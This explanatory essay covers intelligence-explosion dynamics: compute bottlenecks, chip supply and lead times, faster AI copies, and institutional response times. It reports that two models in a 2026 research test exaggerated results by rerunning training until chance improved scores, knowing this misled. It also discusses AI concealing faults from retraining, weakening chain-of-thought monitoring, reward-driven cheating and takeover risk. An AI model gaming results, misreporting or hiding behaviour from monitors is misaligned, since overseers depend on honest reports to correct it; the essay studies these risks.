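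Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), quotes Epoch AI's case for a tight bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which puts ρ at roughly −0.4. Epoch AI thought this would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was told that economic estimates of ρ generally run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100.

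Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And an AI laboratory can learn a lot from training a small model, whereas a factory can't learn much from building a tiny washing machine. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

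Davidson also argues that experiments will need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same machines. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those a laboratory can run. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments doesn't very tightly limit progress, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and could have made up for the lost experiments.

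Davidson lists his reasons roughly from least to most important, and the last is that some ways of improving AI don't need compute-heavy experiments. For example, developers might make substantial progress by building better software around an existing model. Compute would prevent an explosion only if it held back every way of improving AI.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. The table suggests that compute would matter earlier, since a thousand times the labour gives a 32-fold speed-up if ρ is 0 but only a tenfold one if it is −0.2. His lower bound also rests partly on his view, formed in conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling on the speed-up below 30-fold is somewhat implausible, which is close to assuming the answer. He put the chance of a large explosion, in which effective training compute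 would grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, at 10 to 40%.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu were the first to use data from AI laboratories to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution was near zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra compute add nothing. The same limited data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They add that if experiments must keep pace with the largest models, better algorithms alone wouldn't solve the problem, because they would also make those models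 more advanced.

Researchers' guesses suggest that compute is a weak bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for AI 2027 in which AI researchers thought they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In the production function with equal weights, the same cut would slow progress by at least 68% for any ρ at or below zero. But these researchers were imagining a cut to their own compute while the rest of the field carried on as before, so they could still have learned from other people's large experiments.

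Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so if every new generation of AI needs one, about four generations fit in a year. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain to improve the model. They expect long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

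### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, covers the period before AI can do all of AI research. It includes hardware research, growing spending on compute, and AI that automates only part of the work. "Compute-centric" means that an AI's abilities depend on the effective compute used to train it. Suppose AI that can do every job needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of jobs. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing that gap would take four years. Partial automation shortens this, because AIs that can do some of the research help produce the next generation. The model's forecast of about three years for going from 20% to 100% of jobs is therefore for hardware and software improving together.

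Davidson and Houlden's later model starts when AI research becomes fully automated, and holds compute constant. They assume that 30 AIs replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour. They estimated in several ways how much this would speed up software progress. In one survey, five AI researchers' answers implied a 10-fold speed-up when they estimated the total directly, and 28-fold when they estimated each source separately. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

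Davidson and Houlden also needed to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits. A human brain may use about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a lifetime of learning, while they guessed that training the first automated researchers would take 10<sup>28</sup>. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain. People probably don't learn as efficiently as possible either, since they live only a few decades and spend much of that time on things unrelated to their work. Davidson and Houlden put the total room for improvement between a millionfold and 10<sup>16</sup>-fold. In their model, r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches the limit.

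| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, including progress from more compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress in one year would require six years of software progress. Three years is about the time it took to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach without a major new approach to AI. The change they forecast would take far longer than the weeks or hours that Yudkowsky expected, but it would still be extremely fast for any institution that had to respond.

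Most of that speed comes from the initial jump. At the median values of r (1.2) and p (0.3), each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so software would have to double twenty times before its rate of progress doubled. If progress stayed at eight times the recent pace, a year would bring eight years' worth of software improvements, or four years of progress overall. The 60% figure therefore depends more on what 900 times as much labour would achieve on the same computers than on whether r is above 1, the question that has received most of the attention.

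The model sets ρ at 0, so compute slows progress but never caps it. If ρ were −0.4, as in manufacturing, compute would cap software progress at 5.7 times today's pace, and three years of progress in one year would be just out of reach. At −0.2, three years would be possible, but ten would need an average speed-up of twenty times, which would take about 100,000 times today's research labour. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

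Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out the initial jump. They started at today's pace, with software doubling every four and a half months, and averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as now. But the averaged data also imply a p of 1.4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, while most economists expect it to less than double the pace. With the same r and Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years.

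### AI research by AI in 2026

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI had taken over much of the work in AI research but couldn't yet do all of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed down training, and the model seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

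Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. A laboratory that relied on them for research would need people to check everything, which would slow the feedback loop at the stage meant to run without human involvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, couldn't match the human paper's results even though they had probably seen it during training. They evidently had trouble both having good ideas and carrying them out. This was a single task, so the results are weak evidence about AI research in general. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier.

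In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues report a similar weakness. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Tests with a clear score measure a narrower ability than open-ended research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 trials in which models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, but the company wasn't confident that methods found this way would work for large models.

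Reports from the laboratories give a different impression. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic said that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction in the work Claude was doing.

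These reports are compatible with the failed tests, because writing most of the code is very different from doing most of the research. On Tadepalli's formula, AI that can do 26% of the work could raise research output to at most 2.2 times what people alone would produce, even with unlimited computers to run it on, which is useful but far short of an explosion. But the limit rises steeply as the remaining share shrinks, so the jump from 1% to 26% in five months is more worrying than the 26% itself. If the share kept growing at anything like that rate, people would have very little left to do within a few years.

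The rate may not continue, since the remaining tasks may be the hardest. METR (2026) did not believe in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from METR's data that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects lasting several months.

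OpenAI's use of compute provides weak evidence about the compute bottleneck. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that the share of its research compute used to run AI programmers grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress. But it could have used this compute for experiments, so it evidently thought that more artificial labour was worth running fewer experiments. The evidence is weak because a share that can grow 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, and giving up so little doesn't show what would happen if artificial researchers needed half of the machines.

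## How fast computing hardware can be built and run

A software intelligence explosion would begin on whatever hardware existed at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Better chips could keep capacity growing on a constant budget, but growth from higher spending has to slow when companies run short of money. How long the growth can last therefore depends largely on how much of it has come from better chips and how much from higher spending.

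### Better chips, more chips and more money

The compute that companies add each year is their spending on chips multiplied by the performance that a dollar buys. More spending brings more chips only if factories can make them, either by expanding or by making fewer chips for phones and other products. Epoch AI's records of 24 kinds of AI chip give these figures, in constant 2025 dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
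|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Growth in new compute | | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Over the two years, spending went through about 2.3 doublings and performance per dollar about 1.2, so higher spending accounted for roughly two thirds of the growth. In 2025 alone, better chips contributed more than higher spending did, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to make up most purchases. Performance per dollar had hardly risen between early 2023 and mid-2024. Because the gains are uneven, the average gain of 49% a year (90% range: 36 to 66%) is a better guide than any single year's figure.

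The figures for 2026 are less complete. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If performance per dollar kept improving at its average rate, spending on chips must have grown about 68% a year. The largest buyers' capital spending grew at least that fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. These sums cover buildings and other equipment as well as chips.

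An AI chip combines an advanced processor with fast memory, and advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data quickly. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it supplies to Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Most of that growth came from making more chips, and the rest came from making better ones.

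AI already uses nearly all of the capacity in some parts of the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. Diverting capacity from other products would therefore add very little packaging or memory, and increasing those supplies much further requires new factories. The supply of processors for AI could grow about eightfold through diversion if AI companies outbid everyone else. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and phones 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

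A leading laboratory can also increase its compute by taking a larger share of existing AI chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep outgrowing the world's total at that rate. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that could grow only slightly faster than the total.

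Spending is the source of growth closest to a limit. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their operations and capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Epoch AI expected the world's AI investment to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If investment grew 70% a year, it would reach about $10 trillion in a little over four years. Nobody could finance that much unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

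Performance per dollar can keep growing without increased spending. If spending levelled off, the compute added each year would still double every 1.7 years, compared with every nine months recently.

### From a chip design to a running data centre

A better chip design takes months to have any effect. Nvidia's H100 family led purchases for almost two years before Blackwell went on sale in late 2024, and two quarters later Blackwell accounted for 60% of spending. Once a design is ready, the factory makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship and packages them about 8 weeks before. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install them in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. A finished design can therefore be running within about four to seven months of an existing factory switching to it.

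A new factory takes much longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that one takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by October 2026 but did not expect high-volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. TSMC had nearly 20 plants in development at the time. In the past it usually had four or five under construction at once, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

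The chips also need a building and electricity. A data centre for a few hundred thousand chips typically takes one to two years to build, though xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre usually draws about twice as much power as its chips do, because the servers and the building also use electricity. Builders can work on the power plant, the data centre and the chips at the same time, so the slowest of the three determines when the chips can start running.

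Local opposition can add to the delay. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten American states held 41 votes on data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reported that the industry lost almost all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

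A company that loses a vote in one town can try another, so these results probably affect where data centres are built more than how many are built. But about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. If refusals became common there, factories could make chips faster than companies could find sites to run them.

### Whether longer lead times will slow the growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that such delays would soon slow the growth of compute. Investors don't know what a much larger AI system will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the one before, because larger expansions depend on slower kinds of construction.

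| Size of investment | What the company has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | about 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrades to chip factories | about 2 years |
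| About $300 billion | New chip factories | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate there would be a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. Epoch AI accepted that the effect might be only half as large. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for an emergency programme. A laboratory can also keep its training runs growing for a year or two by giving them a larger share of its existing compute.

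By late 2026 the slowdown had not clearly appeared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its spending in 2025. Epoch AI found in June that the size of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion data centre was due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In its 2025 argument, Epoch AI had dated Hyperion to late 2029 or 2030, though the two dates may refer to different stages of construction. Growth in quarterly chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

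Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late supplying data centre capacity. The longest delays in Epoch AI's table apply to investments of around $300 billion, a scale OpenAI had not reached, so the prediction has so far failed only for the shorter delays.

The argument also depends on investors waiting for results before they order more. A factory that takes five years to reach full production doesn't prevent output from doubling every year, as long as companies started enough factories five years earlier. But long lead times do prevent a quick response to a surprise. If a new AI system made chips ten times as valuable in 2027, factories begun in response would reach full production between 2030 and 2032. Until then, AI companies would have to rely on factories already under way, better chip designs and capacity bought from other users.

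### How AI could speed up the hardware

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or works with robots to produce more chips. It expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last. Chip production also has the longest delays, since it needs new factories.

Better chip designs might increase computing power quite abruptly, because existing factories can make them. Suppose the world has one unit of AI compute and its factories add two more in a year, as they roughly did in 2025. If AI then designed a chip ten times as good that the same factories could make at the same rate, they would add 20 units a year. The first month's new chips would have more computing power than all the older chips together. However, a tenfold improvement in one step is a lot to expect. Nvidia took about nine years to make its chips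 37 times as cost-effective, and better manufacturing processes contributed to that gain.

Building more factories would take much more money, which AI might earn. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a knowledge worker. If it earned $20 or even $200 an hour, investors would put trillions of dollars into making more. The extra chips would bring in more revenue, and companies could also assign millions of AI workers to producing chips faster.

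AI software can't do construction work on its own, so this loop eventually needs robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that such an industrial expansion would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. After that, robots might get cheaper as factories made more of them. The paper cites the precedent of solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price fell by about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, making a thousand times as many would cut their price by about 96%.

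The three loops still depend mostly on human work, and their recent doubling times are a starting point for comparing them. For chip production, the doubling times range from that of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025 to that of its sales. TSMC expected its sales to grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

| Loop | Recent doubling time | Delay before an improvement takes effect | What outsiders can see |
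|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 4 months (range 2 to 12) | up to about 3 months, if it needs a large training run | very little |
| Chip technology | 1.7 years | 4 to 7 months after the design is finished | new products and large orders |
| Chip production | 1 to 2 years | 2 years for an upgrade, 3 to 5 for a new factory | building sites, machinery orders, power plants |

If AI made progress in software and chip design ten times faster, software would double in efficiency about every 12 days and chip designs every two months. But each chip would still take months to make and install, so two or three better designs would exist before the first one was running. Growth in chip production would depend on how much robots could shorten factory construction. If they cut the time to build a factory from four years to one, and each year's output of chips and robots was enough to double the number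 of factories, production would double every year.

Growth in chip production would probably look gradual to an outside observer, at least for the first few doublings. Software progress would look the most sudden, since a laboratory could improve its software a thousandfold without constructing a building. Progress in chip technology could look gradual while engineers worked on a design, then sudden once factories switched to it.

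The slower loops are also more likely to keep accelerating once they start. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. An explosion could therefore stall in software if the returns to research are too low, then resume years later through chip production.

Some researchers hope for a transition that depends on factories, because the rest of the world would notice it. Greenblatt and Mallen, who study the risk of AI taking power, point out that a developer trying to multiply chip production would need help from many other companies, including ASML, the Dutch firm that makes much of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands would therefore gain some influence over what happened next. It would also be obvious by then that AI was transforming the economy.

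But Greenblatt and Mallen doubt that AI needs the factories to become capable of taking over. Assuming AI outperforms the best human experts before 2040, they give about a 60% chance that such a system will exist before AI has raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. One reader objected that AI has so far improved through hardware, software and spending growing together, and saw no reason for software to pull ahead at that point. If the reader is right, the slow construction of factories would give much more warning than they expect.

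### Faster minds on the same chips

A fixed stock of chips, like an overhang, can run fewer copies at a higher speed. Grace (2015) writes in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that a faster brain emulation needs more computing power but roughly the same memory.

Suppose a regulator takes 30 days to review a new system. The system keeps running during the review, on chips that can run 1,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at ten times human speed. At the faster speed, each copy can do as much thinking in those 30 days as a person could in 300.

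| Speed | Copies | Subjective time for each copy during the review |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1,000 | 30 days |
| 10 times human speed | 100 | 300 days |
| 100 times human speed | 10 | 8.2 years |

Every row has the same total amount of thinking, 30,000 days, but the copies can do different things with it. A thousand slow copies could check a thousand documents just as well as a hundred fast ones. But if a plan takes 300 days of thinking because each step depends on the result of the last, only the fast copies could finish it before the regulator reached a decision.

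AI companies have a reason to run fewer, faster copies. Greenblatt and Mallen assume that doubling the number of researchers increases research output only as much as making the existing ones 1.6 times as fast. By that rule, the 100 copies in the table would do twice as much research as the 1,000 slow ones, and the ten fastest would do four times as much. The advantage shrinks if the copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

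This choice doesn't depend on how fast the stock of hardware is growing. Even if chip production stopped, the owners could switch from 1,000 slow copies to 100 fast ones, or use better software to speed up all 1,000. Eth and Davidson's estimate implies that running a model of a given ability becomes about four times as efficient each year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the yearly gain at about tenfold. If the owners used the whole gain for speed, minds that began at human speed could reach ten times that speed in one to two years on the same chips.

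Other limits would eventually stop them. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so a thousand chips can't generate a thousand successive words at once. They can share the calculation for each word, but beyond a certain point they spend most of their time fetching data from memory and passing it to each other. Running one copy very fast also tends to waste capacity, because chips work most efficiently when they handle many requests together. Trading copies for speed is therefore less favourable in practice than in the table.

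Distance also limits how fast a brain emulation can run. If its parts had to exchange signals every millisecond of the brain's own time, running it 1,000 times faster than a human brain would leave one microsecond for each exchange. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, so the emulation couldn't be spread across a large data centre. Ten times human speed would leave 100 microseconds, which is enough time for signals to cross one.

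Hardware designers are working on memory and communication as well as raw calculation. Epoch AI's index of how well chips run AI models accounts for all three. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The index measures total capacity, not the speed of a single agent, but the same improvements increase both.

People have no comparable way to speed up their deliberation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different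 and much riskier course.

A regulator could take away the system's extra 270 days by switching it off during the review. A shutdown is easy before the company releases the system but much harder once millions of customers depend on it, and it doesn't affect a competitor's system that is still running.

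## Whether gradual change gives societies time to respond

Switching off one system gives a regulator a little time. A gradual transition should give everyone much more, but it is safer only if people use the time well. The argument that they would has four premises:

1. Gradual change produces small failures before large ones.
2. The small failures resemble the large ones.
3. Institutions notice the small failures and act on them.
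4. Their remedies arrive in time and still work on more capable systems.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

Nuclear weapons are a case where governments had time to respond. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, partly because messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The crisis closely resembled the war both sides feared, and the weapons changed little in the eight months before the agreement. In an AI transition, early crises might not resemble the eventual catastrophe, and the technology could change substantially before governments agree on a remedy.

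### Small failures as warnings

Unlike a bridge or an aircraft, an AI might hide its faults. If it understood that its developers would retrain it for misbehaving, it could behave well until they were no longer able to. Small failures would then become rarer as the danger grew, and people might take this as a sign that the AI was safe.

The usual reply is that gradual change gives developers weaker systems first. Some of these will have the same tendencies as stronger ones but be bad at hiding them, so developers can catch them and learn what to look for. This works only if monitoring improves at least as fast as concealment. One of the main ways to monitor an AI is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluation of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour.

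Early failures may also be poor guides to later ones. A law firm that learns to check its citations after a chatbot invents a legal case is no better protected against an AI that takes over a data centre. But minor and severe failures can have the same cause. An AI that cheats on a test because its training rewarded high scores might also break into a computer to get a high score. The cheating is a useful warning if developers fix its cause, but much less useful if they only block that particular way of cheating.

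Even a clear warning may not lead to action. *Why early singularities are softer* points out that people have little incentive to build and maintain extensive protections against something that seems unlikely. Gradual change strengthens that incentive, because victims can point to real damage, but a long series of minor failures may also teach people to tolerate them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier new technologies, which governments often failed to regulate effectively.

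### How much changes during a response

Whether a remedy arrives in time depends on two numbers. If R is the response time and D is the time AI capability takes to double, then capability doubles R/D times during the response and grows by a factor of

2<sup>R/D</sup>

| Response time | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
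| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 4 | 64 | about 17 million |
| 39 months | 9.5 | about 860 | about 550 billion |

The middle column is close to the recent pace. By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days. Monthly doubling would be more like the start of a software intelligence explosion.

Two years is a realistic time for a legislature to respond with a law. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill on frontier AI, the most capable models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the governor vetoed it, then signed a softer bill the next year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill.

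The European Union's AI Act took about 39 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. The original draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months into the process, so legislators had to add them, and those rules began to apply only in August 2025.

Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. In 2020, an American advisory committee did not meet to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after the trial results came out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests the delay may have been because the drug regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

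The formula is least reliable when its results are largest. Nobody knows what a 17-millionfold increase in capability would mean, and danger need not grow in proportion to it. Some remedies, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, also keep working as AI improves, though a filter that recognises last year's tricks might not. The calculation is most useful for comparing policies. Cutting a 24-month response by six months reduces the growth in capability during it from 4-fold to 2.8-fold if capability doubles every year, and from 64-fold to 23-fold if it doubles every four months.

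AI could help shorten a society's response time. Suppose a two-year response takes six months of research and drafting and 18 months of consultation, negotiation and votes. If AI did the research and drafting ten times as fast, the response would take 18.6 months. With capability doubling every four months, growth during the response would fall from 64-fold to 25-fold. With monthly doubling, it would still be about 400,000-fold. To shorten the other 18 months, people would have to negotiate faster or let AI negotiate for them.

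*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that AI advisers might help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people can make good decisions. If technology advanced ten times as fast but people thought and acted no faster, the effect would be the same as if technology kept its old pace and everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper recommends building AI tools for decision-making now and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. People can respond almost immediately with a remedy they prepared in advance, but only if they guessed the problem correctly.

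### Learning before it is too late to change course

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating any new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is obvious, whole industries and their customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, people built suburbs that could be reached only by car before they understood how cars affect cities.

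Slowing a technology's adoption doesn't necessarily help a society respond to its harms. If people learn about the harms as time passes, but dependence grows with use, slower adoption means they know more by the time they reach a given level of dependence. If they learn only through use, slower adoption delays learning and dependence equally. Two economic models of AI adoption differ on whether learning comes from time or from use.

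Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning takes only time. A new technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries that have adopted it can't go back. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the initial probability that a disaster is coming at some point, and λ the yearly rate at which it would then strike. If nothing has happened after t years, the probability falls to

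p<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup> / (p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup> + 1 − p<sub>0</sub>)

In their example p<sub>0</sub> is 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster takes 20 years on average. The probability drops to 8% after 20 quiet years and to 3% after 40. An industry should switch to the new technology when

N − O > p·λ·η·[O/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (d − 1)·N/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

N and O are the industry's output with the new and the old technology, and g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates. After a disaster, the yearly damage is d times N. η is the chance that the industry can't switch back, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance of getting stuck this year multiplied by everything the industry would then lose.

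With a discount rate of 4% and the old technology growing at 2% a year, it is best to spread adoption over about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and over almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows along with the technology. The term 1/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>), which converts this year's damage into the value of all future damage, rises from 71 to 500. Waiting also sacrifices less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. Faster growth favors slower adoption only when the damage would exceed the new technology's output. In industries where the damage would be smaller than that, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

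Companies left to themselves would adopt a new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing it more heavily where it could do more harm to others, or banning it from the most dangerous industries until it has a longer track record.

This is a reasonable argument for caution about ordinary uses of AI, but it applies less well to an intelligence explosion. The calculation doesn't work if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it can't describe an economy that doubles every year. It also assumes that the technology either can or can't cause a disaster, and that a decade without one makes the danger less likely. But if each new generation of AI brings new dangers, a safe decade with weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. Finally, the model includes only danger from industries that use the technology, although a developer can cause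 harm with an AI that nobody has adopted.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his model people discover a harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to discover it. There are two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The probability of harm is p, and w is the weight people give to the second period. If they adopt AI everywhere at first and can abandon it should it prove harmful, they can expect

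b − p·d + w·(1 − p)·b

The first two terms are the first period's result. The last term is the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be safe. The table shows how widely people should adopt AI in the first period when b is 1, d is 4 and w is 0.9.

| Probability of harm | If people learn nothing | If they learn from use and can reverse it | If they learn from use but can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
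| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | none | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | none | 100% | none |
| 40% | none | none | none |

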